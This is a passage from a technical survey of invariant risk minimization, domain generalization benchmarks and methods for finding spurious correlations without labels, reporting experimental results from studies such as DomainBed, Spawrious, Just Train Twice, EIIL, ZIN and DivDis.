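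The most favourable recent evidence for IRMv1 itself comes from text data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested it on three data sets, with three ways of creating a shortcut: making it an effect of the label, giving it and the label a hidden common cause, or selecting which examples to include. When the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed in the test data, IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by between 6.9 and 58.1 points. On data like the training set, it scored between 2.2 and 11.7 points lower than ordinary training.

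The model in these experiments was a fixed language encoder with one trainable layer, which received 768 numbers per text and learned from tens of thousands of texts. It could not fit every example, so the obstacle that Wald and colleagues describe hardly arose. The experimenters also knew the shortcut in advance and built the environments around it. They did the same with a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in 397,000 biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the pattern for the test. IRMv1 raised average test accuracy from 43% to 79%.

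A shortcut was harder to remove when it carried some meaning of its own. In film reviews, the researchers inserted one actor's name mostly into positive reviews and another's mostly into negative ones. With a penalty weight of 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57% to 67%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76% to 72%. With a weight of 10, overall test accuracy improved slightly, but much of the reliance on the names remained.

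David Lopez-Paz, another inventor of IRM, now says there is limited evidence that it improves on ordinary training. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives two reasons. A label carries only a few bits of information, too few to identify a stable mechanism, and the full optimization problem is so hard that researchers had to use approximations such as IRMv1. Lopez-Paz also concedes there is no recipe for choosing the environments.

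Lopez-Paz proposes applying the same principle to a language model's answers. The model would answer a question from several perspectives, such as those of different medical specialists, and keep only what the answers have in common. Its written reasoning might also reveal a shortcut that a label alone would not, provided that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and he notes that perspectives from a single model cannot expose an error present throughout its training corpus.

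### What each failure counts against

If someone could solve the full IRM problem exactly, with unlimited data, the two-bit counterexample would disappear, because full IRM finds the right predictor there. The counterexample shows that IRMv1 is not a faithful stand-in for IRM. The non-linear construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues also targets the penalized form. Its predictor has a tiny but nonzero penalty, so an exact condition would generally exclude it, although detecting the difference could take exponentially many examples. Overfitting, which affects V-REx and group DRO as much as IRMv1, would also disappear, and the remedy for it is to change how the model is trained.

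The linear theorem and the case of two stable features show a problem with the IRM objective itself. In both, the unwanted predictor meets the condition exactly and has a lower training error than the right one, so a better optimizer would only find the unwanted predictor more reliably.

The linear theorem also points to a limit on every environment-based method. In the example with A and B, the training data would be identical if A + B were a second intended feature and only the difference between A and B were spurious. An algorithm given only the data and the environment labels cannot distinguish the two cases. It needs another environment in which the sum changes, or outside knowledge that A and B are separate.

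A proxy goal can easily be a mixture of this kind. Just as the Maze II agents followed brightness in one colour channel, an agent could learn a blend of several cues that happen to balance across its training environments. IRM can rule out the blend without anyone identifying it, but only if there are enough different environments to break the balance. The number needed depends on how many spurious features there are, which nobody has counted.

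## What do domain generalization benchmarks show?

Domain generalization means training a model on several environments so that it also works in one it wasn't trained on. By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods, including IRM, but each group used its own networks, data and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares nine methods under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped invent IRM.

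### Nine methods on equal terms

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. Two are artificial, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST. Each environment in Rotated MNIST shows digits turned by a different angle. The other five datasets contain real pictures. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one environment and measured accuracy on the one left out, repeating this for each environment. They tried 20 random settings per method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

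Ordinary training (ERM) reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best published method, and beat the published records on three other data sets. The researchers suspect that this came from a larger network, careful tuning, and training images that were randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured. With the same network, tuning and image changes, none of the other eight methods beat ERM's average by more than one point. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which extends this kind of test to models that combine several types of input, attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

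The table gives accuracy in percent for three ways of choosing the settings. The averages cover all seven data sets.

| Data for choosing the settings | ERM, average | IRM, average | Best method, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
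| Test environment (oracle selection) | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Most of IRM's one-point deficit in the first row comes from the DomainNet data set, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. With oracle selection, IRM's small lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, and it was 1.8 points behind ERM on average on the other six data sets.

### Choosing which run to keep

All nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST when their settings were chosen using the training environments. Each score is the average of three tests, one per environment. A rule based on shape would be right about 75% of the time in each test. A network would average 52% if it scored 73% in each of the two tests where colour usually agrees with the label and 10% in the one where it usually disagrees.

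IRM's 70.2% under oracle selection came from the same 20 runs, so some of them must have largely stopped relying on colour. The usual selection rule did not pick those runs because giving up colour lowers accuracy in the training environments, as in the original experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. A successful run will therefore score lower than a failed one on validation images from those environments, and a developer who keeps the most accurate run will discard it.

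Holding out a training environment doesn't solve this, because DomainBed trains on only two Colored MNIST environments at a time. Holding one out leaves a single environment, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

A developer preparing for an unforeseen shift has no data from the test environment, and without it IRM scores at best 51.8% on Colored MNIST, no better than ERM. Reaching 70.2% requires labelled images in which colour is misleading, and anyone who collects those on purpose already knows that colour is the problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, and they point out that someone with enough test data could train on it instead. In CoinRun, training on levels with moved coins worked well.

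A developer can run IRM without specifying the spurious feature, but may need to know it to tell which run worked. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

The choice of training environments can matter more than the choice of method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results from adding a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new environment, the standard methods still did far worse on the reversed environment than on the others, but when colour disagreed 80% of the time, their accuracy was similar everywhere. So one training environment that contradicted the shortcut was enough, and a developer could in principle come across one without looking for it.

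### Real data and changes of style

The WILDS benchmark (Koh and colleagues, 2021) uses data from practical applications, including satellite images, tissue slides and text. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) summarizes its first results. Koh and colleagues tested IRM and a version of CORAL that matches representations across environments instead of groups. Neither did better than ERM on any of the seven data sets. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue slides, the accuracy of both was more than 10 points below that of ERM.

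Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split each method's error into parts to find the causes of such results. On Colored MNIST, most methods made their representations invariant across the training environments but not in the test environment, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues had warned could happen. On Camelyon17, training for invariance made the representations less useful on unseen hospitals, so a method may achieve invariance by discarding useful information.

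How much these results count against IRM depends on what changes between the environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of their seven data sets the pictures look different in each environment, but the relation between picture and label probably stays the same, as when a cartoon of a dog is still labelled a dog. Ahuja and colleagues had argued that IRM and ERM converge on the same predictor under this kind of shift, so near-ties on these data sets are roughly what the theory predicts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether anyone should expect a network to recognize cartoons after seeing only photographs, when in practice it would be easy to collect a few labelled cartoons.

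A more specific version of this criticism starts from a pattern called accuracy on the line. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like the training set also tend to be more accurate on the shifted test data. Some researchers take this as evidence that spurious correlations rarely do much harm.

The two simplest classifiers for Colored MNIST show why that may be a mistake. In training, the shape classifier is right 75% of the time and the colour classifier is right 85% of the time. If colour is right only 10% of the time in the test, the colour classifier does much worse than the shape classifier there. But if colour is right 80% of the time in the test, the colour classifier does better in both training and testing. A benchmark with the second kind of test would reward reliance on colour, and ERM would rightly score highest.

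Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the exact conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Related work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition, that the spurious correlation must reverse in the test data or become much weaker relative to noise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also audited leading data sets and found that most show accuracy on the line, which suggests that these data sets cannot test robustness to spurious correlations.

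The audit covered data sets from both DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The article also describes a harmful correlation in one set of chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

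This criticism removes much of the evidence against IRM but provides none in its favour. Colored MNIST has the required reversal, but IRM clearly beat ERM on it only under oracle selection. When held-out training environments were used for selection, IRM led by two points, but its accuracy was 36%, which is worse than guessing.

A benchmark's average score may also hide a harmful shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the models that do best in training do worst. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the test set. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a comparison of two hospitals in which some of the best models at the first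 were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second, although their average accuracy there was high.

A search for subsets with this property could find some by chance, but the researchers report that the examples within a subset resemble one another in content, which makes chance a less likely explanation. If they are right, harmful spurious correlations are common in real data, and a developer who looks only at the average may not notice them.

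### Dogs on the wrong background

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark in which the spurious correlation does reverse. It consists of about 152,000 realistic pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, made with an image generator and filtered with a captioning program. It has two kinds of test, each at three levels of difficulty.

In the one-to-one tests, each breed has its own usual background. In one test, 97% of bulldogs are in the jungle in the first training environment and 87% in the second, with the rest on a beach. At test time, every bulldog is on a mountain, the usual training background for dachshunds.

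In the many-to-many tests, each pair of breeds shares a set of backgrounds. In the hardest of these tests, bulldogs and dachshunds are on a beach in the first training environment and in snow in the second, while labradors and corgis are on mountains in the first and in a desert in the second. The test images swap the two sets of backgrounds, so bulldogs appear on mountains and in deserts.

The researchers chose the settings using only data from the training environments. The table gives test accuracy in percent for two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50:

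| Test | Network | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | ResNet-18 | 63.1 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
| Average of all six | ResNet-50 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| Many-to-many, medium | ResNet-18 | 51.4 | 42.4 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| Many-to-many, medium | ResNet-50 | 53.1 | 67.8 | 61.0 | 65.2 |

IRM had the lowest average of the six methods tested with the smaller network, which Lynch and colleagues take as confirming the warnings about it. With the larger network, however, it beat ERM by almost two points. In the medium many-to-many test, it went from nine points behind ERM with the smaller network to almost 15 points ahead with the larger one, the best result of any method. On the easy version, IRM had the worst result of any method with the larger network. These results are too unstable to support a general verdict on IRM.

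CORAL beat ERM by more than seven points on average with both networks, and nobody used the test environment to choose its settings. This is the clearest evidence among these benchmarks that a method can gain an advantage from environment labels alone. The margin may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers ranked the tests as easy, medium or hard by how badly ERM did on them. On Colored MNIST, CORAL scored slightly below ERM, at 57.6%, even with oracle selection.

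One likely reason for the difference is label quality. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are wrong, so a network that ignores colour loses accuracy in training. In Spawrious the dog's appearance fully determines the label, so a network can ignore the background without losing accuracy. All six methods reached 98% to 99% accuracy on data like the training set. Selecting runs by their accuracy in the training environments therefore favours neither those that rely on the background nor those that don't. The reward in CoinRun is just as reliable, but the coin's position never varied during training, while the backgrounds in Spawrious did.

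### A false copy of the outcome

Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods, including IRM, V-REx, CORAL and group DRO, on hospital data. One task was to predict which of 30,680 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, with regions of the United States as the environments. Another task was to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, training on two American collections and testing on one from a hospital in another country.

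They measured performance by the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They also trained a comparison model on data from the test environment.

On the original intensive-care data, ERM scored 0.879 in the unseen region and the comparison model scored 0.852. The regions apparently did not differ in any way that mattered, so this test could not distinguish good methods from bad. On the pneumonia task, ERM scored 0.718, well below the comparison model's 0.841. CORAL reached 0.756 and IRM 0.711, but no method consistently beat ERM across the X-ray tasks.

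The researchers then planted spurious features in the intensive-care data. In one experiment, they added an entry to each patient's record that copied the outcome with some errors. The copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, for 50% in a separate validation region, and for 90% in the test region. The table gives the test scores:

| Data for choosing the settings | ERM | IRM | ERM without the false copy |
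|---|---|---|---|
| Training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.879 |
| Validation region | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.871 |

Both methods did worse than guessing when the researchers chose settings on the training regions. Choosing them on the validation region instead raised ERM's score by 0.37, far more than any change of method did. The copy was right only half the time in the validation region, so models that depended on it did badly there and the researchers could reject them.

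A validation environment like this is a compromise between the two main selection rules in DomainBed. A hospital can set aside data from one unusual site without naming any feature or needing data from the place where it will use the model. But Zhang and colleagues made sure that the copy was useless in the validation region. A real site might have the same shortcut as the others, and then validation would not reveal that the model relies on it.

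The specialized methods lost most of their advantage when the copy was less reliable in training. When it was wrong for 40%, 50% and 60% of patients, ERM scored 0.865 and IRM 0.862. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods help only when the spurious correlation is extreme, and that even then they perform much worse than a model that never receives the false feature.

In another experiment, the researchers altered each patient's admission weight with noise related to the outcome. Widening the differences between the training regions raised ERM's score from 0.388 to 0.556 and group DRO's from 0.422 to 0.614. ERM doesn't use region labels, so more varied training data helped it without comparing environments, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

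They also dropped patients from the data so that men had a much higher death rate than women in the training regions and a much lower one in the test region. Adding each patient's gender as an input lowered ERM's score from 0.766 to 0.652 and IRM's from 0.760 to 0.648. So IRM gave no protection against the correlation, even when the spurious feature was a separate input that the model could have ignored.

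### Benchmarks that disagree

Similar problems affect the benchmarks for named-feature methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reanalysed published results for 22 methods. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a larger collection of images. Results on those two benchmarks were negatively correlated overall, so an average over both would be little help in choosing a method.

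Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar problems should rank the methods similarly. To measure how similar two problems are, they train one model with ERM and another with the groups reweighted to equal importance, then compare them on the worst-performing group:

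$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of worst group} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

A high $K$ means the spurious correlation makes the task much harder. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so poor scores on NICO++ probably have causes other than spurious correlation. ImageNetBG, which tests whether classifiers rely on backgrounds, failed all three requirements, and accuracy on it hardly varied between groups or between methods. MultiNLI, the set of sentence pairs on which group DRO had once done notably well, failed the third requirement.

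Colored MNIST, the only data set that this study shares with DomainBed, did not fail. ERM's accuracy varied more between groups on Colored MNIST than on any other benchmark in the study. This is a reason to give IRM's result on Colored MNIST more weight than its average over all seven DomainBed data sets.

Bell and colleagues recommend that a developer with a new problem calculate $K$ and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. This improved the choice of method in five of eight trials. But calculating $K$ requires group labels, and therefore knowledge of the spurious feature, so a developer worried about an unknown feature cannot use $K$ to tell which benchmark resembles the problem.

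### Models that have already seen everything

Most of these experiments started from networks pretrained on about a million labelled photographs. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argues that this pretraining makes it hard to measure how well a method handles unfamiliar data, and recommends training from scratch or pretraining without labels. The problem is greater for models trained on billions of web images, because their training data may include pictures that closely resemble a benchmark's "unseen" cartoons and sketches.

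*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tests whether CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, owes its robustness to having seen the test domains in training. The researchers sorted a large collection of web images into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings, then trained CLIP models on only one kind. These models generalized to the other kind only about as well as models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller standard set of photographs. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness therefore came from having seen both kinds of picture. That may be good enough in practice if the training data include the conditions the model will meet, but it gives less reason for confidence about shifts that web data don't cover.

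Large models also rely on spurious correlations. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for these without first listing suspicious features. They started with the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got wrong out of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures. GPT-4o then suggested which errors came from a misleading feature and what that feature was, and people checked its suggestions. For instance, an umbrella on a sunny day can lead a model to answer that it is raining.

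For each of the 194 errors that passed this check, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without. They kept the 124 cases where the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The procedure identifies a feature only after a model has failed, and it still requires someone to know the right answer.

None of the 15 models tested on SpuriVerse got more than 37.9% of the original 124 questions right, less than the 40.7% expected from guessing. That comparison is harsh because the researchers picked questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models may make similar mistakes. On the generated pictures with the misleading feature, the best score was 51.5%, while the models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The 124 cases are only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, so SpuriVerse is evidence that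 such failures vary widely, but not that they are frequent. All 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

The most interesting result concerns features that were absent from the extra training. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, meaning that they trained them further, on generated pictures for about 70% of the misleading features. They then tested the models on original questions about other misleading features. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, in that order:

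| Data for fine-tuning | Unseen misleading features | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 and 41.6 | 81.2 and 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 and 48.8 | 79.8 and 71.2 |
| Pictures with misleading features | 78.4 and 80.0 | 67.2 and 56.8 |
| Both | 64.8 and 71.2 | 74.5 and 64.7 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring distractions and attending to the whole scene. If so, naming many spurious features could also protect a model against unnamed ones. Alavi, however, found that training a small network against four artificial shortcuts gave it no protection against four others. A large pretrained model may be better at learning such a skill because it already recognizes most of what is in the picture.

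A less encouraging explanation is that the models may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, since in every fine-tuning picture with a misleading feature, the answer it suggests is wrong. This would help with the unseen features but hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on ordinary questions did fall, by 14 points for Qwen and almost 17 for Llama. Mixing ordinary questions into the fine-tuning data recovered about half of that loss and reduced the gain on unseen features, but both models still did far better on those features than before fine-tuning. Both explanations may therefore be partly right, and a test in which the misleading feature sometimes points to the right answer would help separate them.

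## Can a spurious feature be found when nothing is labelled?

Yang and colleagues built SpuriVerse by starting from questions that a model had answered wrongly. Most methods that train without group or environment labels use a model's mistakes in a similar way.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Suppose a Waterbirds classifier has learned only the background. It then misclassifies exactly the exceptions in the training set, the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water. A developer can collect these images and give them more weight without knowing what they have in common.

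Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way (ERM), but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new model on the whole training set, repeating each of those examples many times.

The first model's training has to stop early because a large network eventually fits every training example, which would leave no mistakes to collect. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first model was trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and less well with fewer or more.

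The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In CivilComments, the task is to recognize toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

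The figures that Liu and colleagues report for Waterbirds imply that the first model got about 257 images wrong. These included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 68 landbirds on water, where the background misleads. But more than half, about 136, showed waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right answer. The researchers suspect that the model got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the gain seems to come from giving more weight to waterbirds in general.

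A first model can also supply the environments that invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method known as EIIL:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that IRM's penalty for this model is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM, group DRO or a similar method.

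If the first model uses only the spurious feature, the best division puts every example where that feature agrees with the label into one environment and every other example into the second. The spurious correlation then reverses completely between the two environments, a sharper contrast than a developer would normally find in collected data. On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%.

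*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that builds the division into the network. After a first round of training, the network gets two outputs for each class, one for the examples it classified correctly and a "hard" one for those it got wrong. It then trains again to predict both an example's class and which of the two outputs the example belongs to. The method reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. The hard output for landbirds captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water, so a developer who looked through those images would have a good chance of noticing the water.

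Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) argue in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* that a model's mistakes alone give only a narrow picture of its biases. Their first model also estimates its uncertainty about each example. They then retrain the classifier on separate calibration data, giving misclassified examples more weight when the model was less certain about them.

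### When the first model learns the right feature

All these methods assume that the first model has learned the spurious feature instead of the intended one. Garg and colleagues calculate what follows from this assumption. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and suppose the first model follows that feature except in a small share $\epsilon$ of cases. The exceptions then make up this share of its mistakes:

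$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the exceptions make up 72% of the first model's mistakes, compared with 5% of the training data. In the set that Liu and colleagues collected, the share was about 46%. If the first model had instead learned to recognize the birds, and made mistakes equally often on every background, the exceptions would be only 5% of its mistakes. Repeating the misclassified examples in training would then not reduce reliance on the background.

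Creager and colleagues show that the assumption can fail on Colored MNIST. They varied the share of wrong labels, which is normally 25%. When it was above 20%, colour predicted the labels better than shape did, so the first model learned colour and EIIL did at least as well as IRM. When it was below 10%, the first model learned shape. Ordinary training then did well, and EIIL failed because it built its environments to make shape look unreliable. With a first model programmed to use only colour, EIIL did well at every level of label noise.

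EIIL therefore did the most harm where ordinary training had already learned the right feature. A developer who doesn't know which feature is spurious has no obvious way to tell this case from the one where EIIL helps.

### The same data, opposite answers

Lin and colleagues' pooled table of shapes and colours shows why this problem is hard to avoid. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time, and either could be the stable feature.

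If the first model learns colour, EIIL would put the 85% of examples where colour agrees with the label into one environment and the other 15% into a second. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the examples in each environment, so it looks stable. If the first model learns shape instead, the environments would contain 75% and 25% of the examples, and colour would agree with the label 85% of the time in both. Whichever feature the first model learns will therefore look spurious, and the other will look stable.

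EIIL reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was the stable feature but only 17.8% when colour was. IRM, which used the true environment labels, worked in both cases.

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem arises whenever data are pooled from several environments and the spurious features carry information about the label. Another process could have produced exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels with different stable features, including some that were spurious in the original process.

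The same frequencies can arise in more than one causal order. The shape might come first, then a label that depends on the shape, then a colour that depends on the label. Or the colour might come first, then the label, then the shape. With suitable probabilities, both orders produce the same frequencies, but they differ in which relation will still hold when conditions change. Collecting more of the same data only measures those frequencies more precisely.

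So a method that receives only inputs and labels must make an assumption to succeed. The usual assumption is that networks learn the spurious feature first, which is often reasonable because spurious features are often simpler. But the intended feature could be the simpler one, and the theorem rules out any general way of checking this from the training data.

Lin and colleagues propose to add information that someone has recorded for other reasons, such as the date or place of each example. Their algorithm, ZIN, uses this information to divide the data into environments. One part of it looks for the division that makes the current features look least stable, and the other looks for features that remain stable anyway. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, it finds the right features only if two conditions hold:

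- Once the intended features are known, the extra information must reveal nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on the extra information must change that feature's relation to the label.

The first condition rules out freely assigning individual examples, which EIIL allows, because an algorithm with that freedom could split the data by label. The second condition is the familiar requirement that the spurious correlation vary.

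The researchers tested ZIN on CelebA photographs in which gender was a misleading guide to whether a person was smiling. They gave it up to seven other descriptions of each face, such as whether the person was young or had blond hair. With one description, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. Some of these descriptions are correlated with gender, since nearly all the blond people in CelebA, for example, are women. ZIN therefore looks more promising for a developer with many loosely related records than for one with only a few.

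In another test, models learned to identify types of land cover from satellite data outside Africa and were then tested on data from Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy when it used location and 62.5% when it used climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Climate helps to predict what grows in a place, so it violates the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% without extra information, and Lin and colleagues suspect that its first model happened to learn the spurious features here.

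### Group labels in the validation set

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose its settings, including when to stop the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent when they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation data, which requires group labels, and when they chose them by average accuracy, which does not. It also includes CVaR DRO, which minimizes the loss on a fixed share of examples with the highest current loss, and Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model alongside a corrected one.

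| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

When the researchers chose training settings by average accuracy, all three methods did worse than ordinary training had done with group labels in the validation data (72.6% and 47.2%). Choosing by average accuracy tended to lead to longer training and weaker penalties on large weights, which both encourage memorization.

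Just Train Twice needed only a few labels. It still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. Labelling 119 backgrounds takes very little time, but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to know that the background needs labelling.

This hidden use of group labels is common. Garg and colleagues compare seven specialized methods that need no group labels for the training set, but four of them, including Just Train Twice, EIIL and last-layer retraining, use group labels in the validation set. Ye, Zheng and Zhang also describe research on methods that need no group annotation "except for model selection". Hidden use of labels can also make published figures hard to compare. Garg and colleagues list EIIL at 87.3% on Waterbirds, almost nine points above the figure in the original paper, possibly because the settings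 were chosen differently.

Garg and colleagues choose their method's settings without group labels. They treat the network's easy and hard branches as if they were the true groups and monitor accuracy on the worse one. But the Waterbirds validation images still help, because waterbirds and landbirds each appear on both backgrounds about equally often. The data set's creators arranged this because they knew that the background was the spurious feature. A developer who set aside part of a biased training set for validation would have far fewer examples that break the correlation.

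*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests this harder situation. Most of its data sets have 800 training images and 200 validation images with the same bias, so the rarest groups have eight training images and two validation images each. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it a poor way to choose among dozens of models. The study concludes that this shortage makes model selection unreliable and seriously hinders the use of such methods where safety matters.

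*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) proposes using self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled inputs, to both train and validate without group labels. On five data sets, this method did better than other methods that never use group labels and about as well as some that use them in validation. The paper notes that these benchmarks differ from real situations, in which nobody knows which combinations of features are missing or rare.

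### Predictors that disagree

Methods that learn from mistakes need some training examples where the spurious feature and the goal differ, and the original CoinRun levels had none. An agent that goes right gets the coin in every level it completes, so the levels it fails are the ones with difficult jumps or enemies. Extra practice on those levels would only make it better at going right.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method for such cases, called DivDis. It trains several predictors that all fit the training data and then chooses between them:

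1. Give one network two or more output layers, called heads, and train each head to predict the training labels.
2. At the same time, run the heads on unlabelled data from the new conditions, and penalize them if one head's predictions carry information about another's.
3. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

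The penalty in the second step is the mutual information between two heads' predictions,

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is how often one head predicts $a$ while the other predicts $b$. It is zero when the predictions are independent. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head could always give the opposite of another head's answer while using the same feature. Mutual information is high in that case too, since either answer reveals the other.

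The unlabelled data must include examples where the spurious feature and the intended one predict different labels. Suppose it contains waterbirds and landbirds on both water and land, with all four combinations equally common. A head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background then make independent predictions, and the penalty is zero. If instead every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, the two heads always agree, and the penalty is log 2 (about 0.69). Two identical heads would get the same penalty, so training does not favour heads that use different features.

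For CoinRun, the unlabelled data would have to include levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end. Nobody would have to realize beforehand that the coin's position mattered, but a person would later have to say, for a few of those levels, whether the agent should go to the coin or to the end.

Lee and colleagues tested their method, DivDis, on Waterbirds after removing every exception from the training set. For the unlabelled data, they used the ordinary validation images, which do contain exceptions. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. Two separately trained networks reached only 36.0% when the researchers chose between them in the same way, because both had learned the background. With four labels, DivDis did better than last-layer retraining did with 128.

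They also combined handwritten digits with cars and trucks, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done, and made the digit match the label in every training image. DivDis reached over 75% accuracy, while ordinary training, group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than guessing. A single label was enough to choose the right head. A person could also choose without a new label by looking at heatmaps of the image regions each head used, which showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone still had to recognize the spurious feature, but recognizing it after the method had found it is much easier than listing it in advance.

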